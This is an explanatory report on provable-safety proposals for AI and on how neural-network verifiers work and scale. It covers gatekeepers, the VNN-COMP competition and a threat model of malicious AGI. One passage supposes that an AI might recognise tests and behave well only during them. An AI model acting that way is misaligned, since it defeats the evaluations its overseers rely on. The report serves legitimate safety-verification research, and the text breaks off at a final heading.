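# Why provable-safety proposals favor code distillation over direct neural network verification

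## What do provable-safety proposals want to verify?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. The field developed in the 1980s around computer hardware and software, and by 2000 chip designers used it routinely. Some AI safety researchers have recently proposed extending it to powerful AI, so that each system would need a proof that it stays within certain limits. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process, not a programmer, sets the weights from examples, and a person can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them.

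The best-known of these proposals comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research. Its oddest feature is that the proofs would mostly be about ordinary program code running in place of neural networks, rather than about the networks themselves. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) introduces this idea with the word "controversially". Whether Tegmark and Omohundro are right to prefer code depends on how much anyone can prove about a network directly, and how much work that takes.

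### Proofs and tests

Adding two numbers shows how a proof differs from a test. Suppose a program takes two whole numbers a and b, written in binary, and returns their sum. The *specification* is the requirement that a proof has to establish, written in a formal language. Here it is a single line stating that for all a and b, the output equals a + b. A tester runs the program on some pairs of numbers and checks the answers, which misses any bug that appears only on an untried pair. If each number has 64 binary digits, there are 2^128 pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years to test them all.

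A proof reaches all the pairs by way of the program's structure. The schoolbook method works through the digits from right to left. At position i it takes the digits aᵢ and bᵢ and the carry cᵢ from the position before, and it produces an output digit sᵢ and a new carry cᵢ₊₁ such that

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁.

The three values on the left are each 0 or 1, so checking eight cases is enough to determine whether the program's digit step obeys the equation. We then multiply the equation by 2^i and add it up over all n positions. The carry that leaves one position enters the next, so these terms cancel in pairs. The starting carry is zero, which leaves a + b = s + 2^n·cₙ. The output digits with the final carry in front are therefore exactly the sum, for numbers of any length.

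For a computer, a proof is a string of symbols in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a small program that tests whether a string is a proof. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. This asymmetry makes provable safety conceivable. If an untrusted AI writes a program and a proof, both far too long for a person to read, a person can still trust the result by trusting the 300 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore allow AI to write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

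Developers of large AI models currently rely on tests, which find some faults but miss others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests can also be used to estimate a failure rate. The paper suggests that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, since the usual 95 percent upper bound would be about three per million. Such estimates also assume that conditions stay as they were during the test. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, and a system that could recognize a test might behave well only during tests.

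A proof establishes only what the specification states. A provably correct adder may still be slow, or let an eavesdropper learn the numbers it adds, unless the specification also includes requirements for speed and secrecy.

### Three things a proof can be about

When the system is an AI, the proof can be about the trained network itself. Such a proof comes from a *neural-network verifier*, a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" (with an input that violates the specification) or "unknown". If the result is "holds", the network is deployed unchanged.

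The proof can be about a program extracted from the network instead of the network itself. This report uses *code distillation* to mean turning what a trained network has learned into ordinary program code. The program then replaces the network in deployment.

Alternatively, a person can write a specification and have an AI model write a new program together with a proof that the program meets it. Tegmark calls this *vericoding*. Verification doesn't need to involve the network's internals, because only the new program is deployed, not the model that wrote it.

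All three approaches could produce a reliable adder, but each is hard for a different reason. Proving that a network adds correctly requires reasoning about weights in which nobody can see a loop or a carry. Distillation requires finding the loop and the carry, and it leaves open whether the extracted program still does what the network did. Vericoding avoids both problems but needs a specification good enough to write the program from. That specification takes one line for addition, but nobody has one for translating a novel.

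### The proposal of Tegmark and Omohundro

Tegmark and Omohundro begin from an adversary. They suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, may turn out malicious or fall into malicious hands, and they look for a constraint that even a far cleverer opponent could not get around. Proof qualifies, in their view, because no amount of intelligence enables a system to prove a falsehood. Their building block is *proof-carrying code*: software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed this in a 1998 thesis, and its original applications were modest ones such as type safety, which means roughly that a program never treats one kind of data as another. They want to extend it to requirements such as never letting anyone into a computer without valid credentials and, eventually, to AGI itself.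 They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task needs. Machine learning already beats human programmers at this for many tasks, translation and image generation among them, but it leaves the result inside a black box.
2. Write the specification. This stays in human hands, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
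4. Generate a proof that the code does so.

In 2023 they thought the last two steps were the hardest. People had done both for seL4, the small core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. Verification tools of the time, such as the language Dafny, still needed a human to supply hints in complicated places. They expected AI to take over this work, much as it had taken over the search for good moves in chess and Go.

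The original proposal describes two routes for the third step. A language model can write the code directly, or a second AI with full access to the first AI's network can work out which algorithm the network has learned and rewrite it as code. The second route uses *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a trained network's internals to find out which algorithms it has learned. The proposal therefore includes both distillation and vericoding, although the term "vericoding" came later.

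Beyond the four steps lies a plan for enforcement. Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide industry standard for chips and operating systems that run only code carrying a proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. Under such a regime it matters a great deal which kinds of system can carry a proof, because a network about which nobody can prove the required property is a network that nobody can deploy. (The regime would also sit awkwardly with the first of the four steps. Training a network means running it, over and over, before there is a finished system to prove anything about.)

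In this setting, they predict that powerful deployed systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of systems such as language models appear "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". They give this reason in one sentence, without reviewing neural-network verifiers. They don't say how large a network the tools of 2023 could handle, for which properties, or how the required computation was growing. Elsewhere, they argue that networks owe their advantage to learning rather than running, so replacing one with code should sacrifice little performance. This argument doesn't establish whether replacement is necessary. Evidence on that question has to come from the people who build verifiers and measure their performance.

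In that sentence, Tegmark and Omohundro claim only that verification would not be *easy*, and another argument in the same paper implies that it cannot be impossible in principle. Drawing on Gödel's completeness theorem, they reason that a computer has only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. The same applies to a network running on a digital computer. It accepts finitely many possible inputs of a given size and does fixed arithmetic on each, so any precise requirement on its outputs can either be violated or be proved, if only by a hopelessly long proof that checks every input. Messiness can make a proof long and hard to find, but it cannot rule one out when the requirement holds, so the choice between networks and code depends on how much work verification takes.

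### From distillation to vericoding

Tegmark's emphasis has since shifted. In a December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented distillation as the answer for cases where an AI cannot yet write the desired tool itself. A black-box network would learn the task, and an "AI neuroscientist" would then study the network and re-implement what it had learned in a form better suited to proof. He demonstrated this with binary addition, which he described as a toy example.

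In November 2025, in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark still spoke of extracting knowledge from networks but no longer mentioned the neuroscientist or interpretability. He now proposed that the AI itself examine what it knows and export it as verified code through vericoding, which had success rates from 27 to 82 percent depending on the programming language. He compared this to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio inventing a better algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than send Bengio along to steer.

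The change partly reflects a different judgment about timing. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an AI at or above human level might be able to put its own black-box knowledge into code, since humans are the only species that does this fairly well. The method might then become available only after AGI existed, which some researchers think would be too late. In the later talk, Tegmark treats the same observation as grounds for hope. Cats cannot code, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and he conjectures that the share a mind can export keeps growing with its intelligence. The evidence from humans is mixed, since people can write down how to do long division but hardly anyone can do the same for recognizing a friend's face.

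Moving from distillation to vericoding also changes how much assurance a proof would give. A distilled program inherits its behavior from a network that people have already observed, so they can compare the two. A vericoded program has to satisfy only its specification, and the AI decides anything the specification leaves out. Safety therefore depends more on the second of the four steps, which Tegmark and Omohundro reserve for people.

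### Guaranteed Safe AI

Other proposals that call for proofs allow for deploying a neural network. In May 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described a wider family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. These approaches require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. "Verifier" is much broader here than "neural-network verifier" and covers anything that produces such a guarantee.

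The proposals include a world model because many requirements concern consequences. A requirement that a drug-design system never output a molecule on a certain list can be stated without any chemistry, but a requirement that its products poison nobody needs a model of what molecules do to people. A proof of the second requirement is only as reliable as that model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the guaranteed probability is only about 37 percent.

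They let the verifier examine either the AI system or only its output, and the guarantee counts "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". This adds a fourth possibility to the three above, a proof about a single output. The network runs, but its proposals take effect only after they pass a check. For example, one can guarantee that a chess network never plays an illegal move without understanding the network or proving anything about it, because a short verified program can reject any illegal move it suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro would also let an inscrutable AI recommend an action, provided it supplied a proof that the action was safe.

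Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers by the strength of what they deliver, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Results of tests: improvised (1), standardized (2), or generated at random from a template (3) |
| 4–5 | Results of an automated hunt for failures, from outside the system (4) or with a view of its internal states (5) |
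| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever, at level 7 starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold, including a proof that the probability is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

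They say strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, since a simple checker can replace the human reader. The scale does not favor code, because an error-free neural-network verifier that answers "holds" reaches level 9, just as a proof about a program does.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" spends one paragraph of its discussion of verifiers on replacing networks with verifiable software, which it credits to Tegmark and Omohundro and calls a complementary approach. A close relative of distillation is to extract a readable decision procedure from a network and prove its safety directly, without a separate world model. The paper treats this as an alternative to Guaranteed Safe AI and gives a reason to doubt that it will be easier. The rules of chess are far simpler than any procedure for playing chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry are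 simpler than a program that is good at proving geometry theorems. Likewise, a readable model of the world may be easier to get than a readable version of a highly skilled AI. The paper leaves this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each field of application.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the first of those seventeen authors, had meanwhile taken the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan, which was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The proofs were to cover a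 controller together with a model of its surroundings. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded projects lists neural-network controllers among the things the programme's formal languages must be able to describe, so a network could remain in the finished product.

The programme has since dropped much of that plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records that in November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team to develop special machine-learning capabilities for the programme, because commercial progress seemed likely to supply many of them anyway. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work into open-source tools with which large numbers of AI agents can produce formal proofs. Another reason Ammann gives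 for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The applications have narrowed to cybersecurity, at least at first. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, which refers to the revised thesis, the agency is backing eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. The targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA chose cybersecurity because AI-assisted attacks had made the need urgent and because results there come quickly. The choice therefore doesn't support the view that networks are too messy to verify, although the work closely resembles the future Tegmark describes, in which AI writes proofs about conventional programs.

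Neural networks remain within the programme's longer-term scope. Ammann wants to verify physical systems that contain neural controllers, and calls describing a network formally "less a semantic challenge than a practical one". Ammann concedes that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and looks instead to *neural certificates*. The classic model is the Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If it falls at every step from every state except the resting point, the system must settle down. Finding such a function by hand is hopeless for a complicated system, but a small network can be trained to serve as one. A neural-network verifier must then prove that this network's output falls from every such state.

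## How does a neural-network verifier work, and why does its cost grow?

A neural-network verifier takes every requirement in the same form, including the requirement that a Lyapunov function decrease from every state. The user supplies a function f that a network computes, an *input domain* X (the set of inputs the proof must cover), and a condition P on the output. The verifier must either prove that P(f(x)) is true for every x in X or find an x in X for which it is false. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number.

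Much of the research concerns *local robustness*, the property that a network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one input. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "cat". X then contains every image whose pixels each differ from the photograph's by at most some small ε, and P requires the score for "cat" to stay above every other score. The difference between two scores is a weighted sum, so a verifier can add it to the network as a last layer and then only has to find how low that number can go.

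A "violated" answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the offending input. To answer "holds", the verifier has to show that no input in the box violates the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools in the field's yearly competition receive each specification as a description of a violating input. The tools prove the property by showing that no such input exists.

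Verification is hard because neural networks are nonlinear. A network computes in layers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The most common choice is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear function, the whole network would be one weighted sum, and its largest value over a box would be easy to find by setting each input to its upper limit if its weight is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

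### A network with two neurons

Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1, and try to prove that f(x) ≤ 0.5. The claim is true, with nothing to spare. The function is 0 up to x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there. A person can see this from a sketch, but nobody can sketch a function of a thousand inputs, so a verifier works with limits.

The crudest method is interval arithmetic. If x lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −1.5 and 0.5, so it outputs one between 0 and 0.5. The difference is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is true but too weak. No single x gives both values, because the first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this because the intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same x. Splitting the domain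 into small pieces doesn't help here, because on a piece from a to b to the right of 0.5, the bound is b − (a − 0.5) = 0.5 + (b − a), which is always slightly too high.

A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Over the whole domain, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. For the second neuron, which enters with a minus sign, the verifier needs a line underneath. Any line through the bend with a slope between 0 and 1 will do, and a slope of 0.5 gives ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ 0.5(x − 0.5). Then

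f(x) ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75.

This time x appears in both lines and cancels, so the bound is better than 1. It is also the best bound this kind of approximation can give. With slope a, the bound is 1 − 0.5a if a is at most 0.5 and 1.5a if a is larger, so it is smallest at a = 0.5.

To finish the proof, the verifier splits on the sign of x. If x < 0, both neurons output zero, so f(x) = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x, and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, because ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ x − 0.5. So f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The second neuron can still be on or off in this case, but the bound is tight enough that the verifier doesn't need to split on it. The two cases cover the domain, so the property holds. If the claim were f(x) ≤ 0.4 instead, the search would end with a violating input such as x = 0.5.

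### Bound propagation

Real verifiers do the same thing for many neurons at once. *Bound propagation* means computing guaranteed limits on a network's values, layer by layer. For each neuron, the verifier finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the ReLU's input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. Only an *unstable neuron*, where l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. The verifier bounds the ReLU's output from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and from below by the line αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

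*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this kind. CROWN works backwards from the output. It first replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed those neurons, and repeats both steps for each earlier layer until it has a single linear function of the input that bounds the output from above. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for every neuron in the earlier layers, treating each in turn as if it were the output.

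CROWN's computation grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. A single run of the network takes about mn² multiplications, so CROWN takes roughly as much computation as running the network once for every neuron in it. That is little computation for a result that covers infinitely many inputs. Zhang and colleagues obtained bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

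CROWN sets the lower slope by a fixed rule, 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise. In the example, the second neuron has l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the slope is 0 and the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a method, later known as α-CROWN, that adjusts the slopes with the same gradient methods used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time and still preserve *soundness*, the property that whatever a verifier reports as proved is true. This assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. In the example, α-CROWN would find the slope of 0.5 and the bound of 0.75.

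### Branch and bound

Bound propagation alone is *incomplete*, meaning that it returns "unknown" when its bound is too weak. *Branch and bound* removes this limitation for ReLU networks. When a bound fails to settle the query, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. It bounds each case and splits again wherever the bound still fails. Once a case fixes every neuron, the network is linear there and needs no approximation, so the procedure is *complete*, meaning that it settles every query given enough time. With a time limit, a complete verifier leaves some queries open, like an incomplete one, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

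In the small example, splitting on the sign of x just shortened the box, because the neuron's input was x itself. Deeper in a network, the condition "this neuron is on" depends on a weighted sum of other neurons, and the inputs that satisfy it rarely form a box. Plain CROWN ignores such conditions, so it can run out of neurons to split before it has a proof. Suppose it has split both neurons of the example and is checking the case x < 0 and x ≥ 0.5. No such x exists, but with the conditions left out, f becomes 0 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x, which reaches 1.5 at x = −1, and there is no neuron left to split.

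*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by adding each condition to the bound with an adjustable weight β ≥ 0. The case requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0, so adding β(x − 0.5) never lowers the expression at points in the case, and its maximum remains a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the sum is 0.5 − x + x − 0.5 = 0, which is below 0.5. If the verifier also uses the condition x < 0, the weights can lower the bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty.

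β-CROWN is faster than the older way of handling such conditions, which was to solve a linear program for each case, that is, to optimize a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programs are slow to solve and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). With the best slopes and weights, and the same limits on each neuron, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program. On 100 robustness queries about one small image classifier, an older verifier based on linear programs averaged 1,021 cases and 2,368 seconds per query, and it reached its one-hour limit on 36 percent of them. β-CROWN averaged 208,018 cases and 118 seconds per query, and it ran out of time on 3 percent. It took a twentieth of the time despite examining about 200 times as many cases, because it spent far less time on each one.

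Splitting also accounts for much of what verifiers can prove. For one classifier of handwritten digits, trained to resist small disturbances, CROWN alone proved robustness for 1 percent of 200 test images, while β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5 percent. An attack program failed to find a violation for 76.5 percent, which leaves 6 percent of the images neither proved robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

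### Exact encodings and reachable sets

Other verifiers leave the search to general-purpose solvers. Tjeng and colleagues translate the network into a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. For the first neuron of the example, with output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ a, y ≤ x + 1 − a.

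If a = 1, the constraints force y = x, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A solver begins by letting a take fractional values. The largest possible y is then at a = (x + 1)/2, which gives the line 0.5x + 0.5 again. So despite the different encoding, the solver relaxes and splits much as branch and bound does.

A related family of verifiers uses *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. The classic example is Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, also records why a combination of on and off neurons leads to a contradiction, so that the search can avoid reaching the same contradiction again.

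The last family pushes a whole set of inputs through the network and checks the outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) covers several such tools. CORA and PyRAT use *zonotopes*, shapes made by stretching, shearing and flattening a box. A weighted sum turns one zonotope into another exactly, but a ReLU bends it, so the tool must enclose the bent shape in a new zonotope. It usually does this by bounding each ReLU between two parallel lines, which gives a bound of 0.875 in the example. The tools nnenum and NNV use *star sets*, which can also carry linear constraints, so they can represent a bent shape exactly if the tool cuts it in two at the bend. In the example this produces three pieces, for x below 0, between 0 and 0.5, and above 0.5.

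| Method | Upper bound in the example | Complete for ReLU networks? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | No | About two runs of the network |
| CROWN, fixed slopes | 1 | No | About one run per neuron |
| Zonotopes, without splitting | 0.875 | No | Grows with the number of unstable neurons |
| CROWN, optimized slopes | 0.75 | No | As for CROWN, at every step of the optimization |
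| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | 0.5 | Yes | Up to 2^n cases, each cheap |
| Mixed-integer or SMT solving | 0.5 | Yes | Up to 2^n cases, each usually a linear program |
| Exact star sets | 0.5 | Yes | Up to 2^n sets |

Here n is the number of unstable neurons. Leading tools combine several of these methods. For instance, the α,β-CROWN verifier first tries to find a violation quickly by running an attack, then tries bound propagation alone, and uses branch and bound only if both fail.

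### The worst case

Every complete method in the table may have to check up to 2^n cases, because each of the n unstable neurons may be on or off. The actual number can be lower. The example has two unstable neurons but only three possible combinations, and the proof needed only two cases. Even a cleverer method probably could not always avoid exponential growth. Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violating input is *NP-complete*, which means that a violation is easy to check once found, and that a fast method for finding one in any network would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

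The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the problem known as 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. The clause then becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

If all three parts are false, the inner sum is 0 and y = 0. If at least one is true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. The last layer adds the y values of all k clauses. Its output is k exactly when the chosen values satisfy every clause, so a verifier that could prove the output stays below k would also prove that the puzzle has no solution.

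The proof must also exclude input values such as 0.5, which are possible because network inputs are real numbers. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 passes that test. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in this step and in the other half of the proof, so the result still holds. One test that works requires ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), the distance of x from 0.5, to equal 0.5. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Keeping the number of ReLUs below a fixed limit does remove it, because that also limits the number of cases.

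If the usual belief is right, the theorem shows that no method is fast on *all* networks. But its proof uses networks built to encode puzzles and doesn't establish how often training produces similar ones, so it means less for trained networks than it may seem to. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and hence up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network, to prove that 42 of these networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft straight ahead. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tighter limits settled all the rest. Other properties were harder. One took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more.

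The theorem also matters for proposals that rely on easily checked proofs. When a network violates a property, the input that triggers the violation is short evidence of it. If every true property of a network also had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be the same, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the classes differ, the shortest proof for some networks is exponentially long, so checking it is slow even if the checker runs in time proportional to the proof's length. In branch and bound, the proof is in effect the list of all the cases with a bound for each, so it grows with the search.

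### What drives the cost in practice

Stable neurons add almost no work for the verifier, so the difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many neurons are unstable than on how many there are in total. Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs largely because most of the ReLUs were always on or always off over the small boxes they checked.

That number depends heavily on the size of the input domain. If x ranges only from 0.6 to 1, both neurons of the example are always on, and f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 without any approximation. On the wider domain, both are unstable. Katz and colleagues measured the effect by proving local robustness around a single input of a collision-avoidance network, which takes five numbers as input. With changes of up to 0.01 in each number, the proof took 6 seconds. At 0.025 it took 221 seconds, at 0.05 it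 took 1,331, and at 0.1 it took 14,560, or about four hours. The property held every time, so proving it for a box ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. Tjeng and colleagues found something similar when they computed a classifier's neuron limits over all possible images instead of the small box around each test image. The average number of search steps rose from 1.9 to 650, although the property was the same.

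Depth adds to the problem because errors compound from layer to layer. At an unstable neuron, the upper line, the line of slope 1 and the zero line enclose a triangle of area u|l|/2, so doubling both limits quadruples the area. Loose limits in one layer therefore lead to looser limits in the next, which make more neurons there appear unstable and give them larger triangles. In a deep network, the final bound can be sound but too loose to be useful.

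Language models are also harder to verify than ReLU networks. They are *transformers*, and their central operation, attention, multiplies numbers computed from one word by numbers computed from another. In a ReLU network, a verifier only has to multiply variables by fixed weights, but in attention both factors vary. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest flat upper bounds on their product are the planes 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = k = 0 both equal 1, though the product is 0. Splitting a ReLU at its bend removes this kind of error, because the function is exactly linear on each side. Halving the range of q or k only halves the largest gap, which never reaches zero, so branch and bound is no longer guaranteed to finish after finitely many splits.

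Attention then passes these products through the *softmax*, which uses exponentials and a division to turn a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which presented the first robustness verifier for transformers, notes that verification is also difficult because the output at each position in the text depends on the input at every position. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derived tighter bounds for the softmax but left tight bounds for the products to future work.

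Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, addressed the products but still described the verification of transformers as "at a very early stage". Their method uses whichever of the two planes is lower. The smaller of two numbers A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so this turns the product into a problem about ReLUs, which already have good approximations with adjustable slopes. They tested the method on small transformers that classify sentences as positive or negative, and let only one word vary at a time. For models with one layer, the new bounds were hardly better than the old ones. With six layers, they could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large, which shows how much error the older method had accumulated across the layers. Running time also rose with depth. On one of the two datasets, finding the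 largest provable change took 6 seconds on average for one layer and 974 seconds for six.

Finally, all these bounds have to fit in memory. Verifiers are fast largely because GPUs process many cases at once, but the GPUs available to VNN-COMP entrants in 2026 had only 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. A full table of coefficients between two layers of 100,000 neurons each would have 10^10 entries and take up 40 gigabytes at ordinary precision, for a single case. The slopes also take up memory. If every neuron's limits have their own set of slopes, a network with L layers of d neurons has on the order of L²d² slopes, or 100 million for ten layers of a thousand neurons. Wang and colleagues considered this too many to optimize, so they made neurons in the same layer share slopes, which reduces the number to about L²d but loses some accuracy. Looser bounds require more splitting, so limited memory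 also makes the search longer.

### What better algorithms gain

Much current research aims to shrink the search by choosing better neurons to split. A poor early choice wastes computation because the verifier then repeats much of the same work in both halves of the problem. The usual rules quickly estimate which split will help most. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts more computation into the choice. It picks 10 or 15 promising neurons, tries splitting each one, tries a second split in both resulting halves, and measures the effect before choosing. It does this only for the first few decisions, then returns to a faster rule.

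One version scores a split by how many other neurons it makes stable. A split that stabilizes *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favors balanced splits, because a lopsided one leaves one half almost as hard as the original problem. Stabilizing five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while stabilizing nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8.

Adding lookahead to Marabou, a leading verifier and the successor to Reluplex, raised the number of solved queries in one set of 235 from 30 to 47, a gain of 57 percent. This was by far the best result, and it required a lookahead depth of 5; at a depth of 4 or 6, Marabou solved 36. Across all six sets of queries, with the same basic splitting rule, the total solved rose from 1,192 to 1,228, or 3 percent. In α,β-CROWN, another leading verifier, which already used a one-step form of lookahead, queries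 that needed branch and bound finished 15 to 24 percent faster on average, but the tool solved only two more of the 1,072 it attempted.

Lookahead can still make a large difference to a single query. With it, one hard query in Marabou took 66 seconds instead of 538, while an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2 because the trial splits took longer than the proof. But where the number of cases grows exponentially, doubling with each additional unstable neuron, an eightfold speedup lets the verifier handle only three more neurons in the same time.

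## How large are the networks that verifiers can handle?

In the field's yearly competition, verifiers have proved properties of VGG16, a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training), but they struggle with transformers that have fewer than 80,000 parameters. The difficulty of a query depends on much more than the size of the network, and the competition's results also depend on who chooses the queries.

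### The rules of the competition

Researchers propose *benchmarks* for VNN-COMP, which are sets of related queries. Each query, or *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The proposers choose all three, and the time limits within a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a proposer could submit six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. (Two of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 went over the limit, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours.)

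Each tool runs on a single rented cloud machine, which its developers choose from three types that cost the same. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a machine with one GPU and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. An AI company could give a verifier thousands of times as much computing power, so an instance that times out in the competition may still be solvable.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. A tool that is right with probability p gains 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above 93.75 percent. The organizers then rescale each benchmark's points to give the best tool 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much toward the ranking as one with a thousand.

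The entrants also vote on which benchmarks to score. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the entrants form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote form a smaller extended track. Between 2025 and 2026 the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

### What the winner's 94 percent measures

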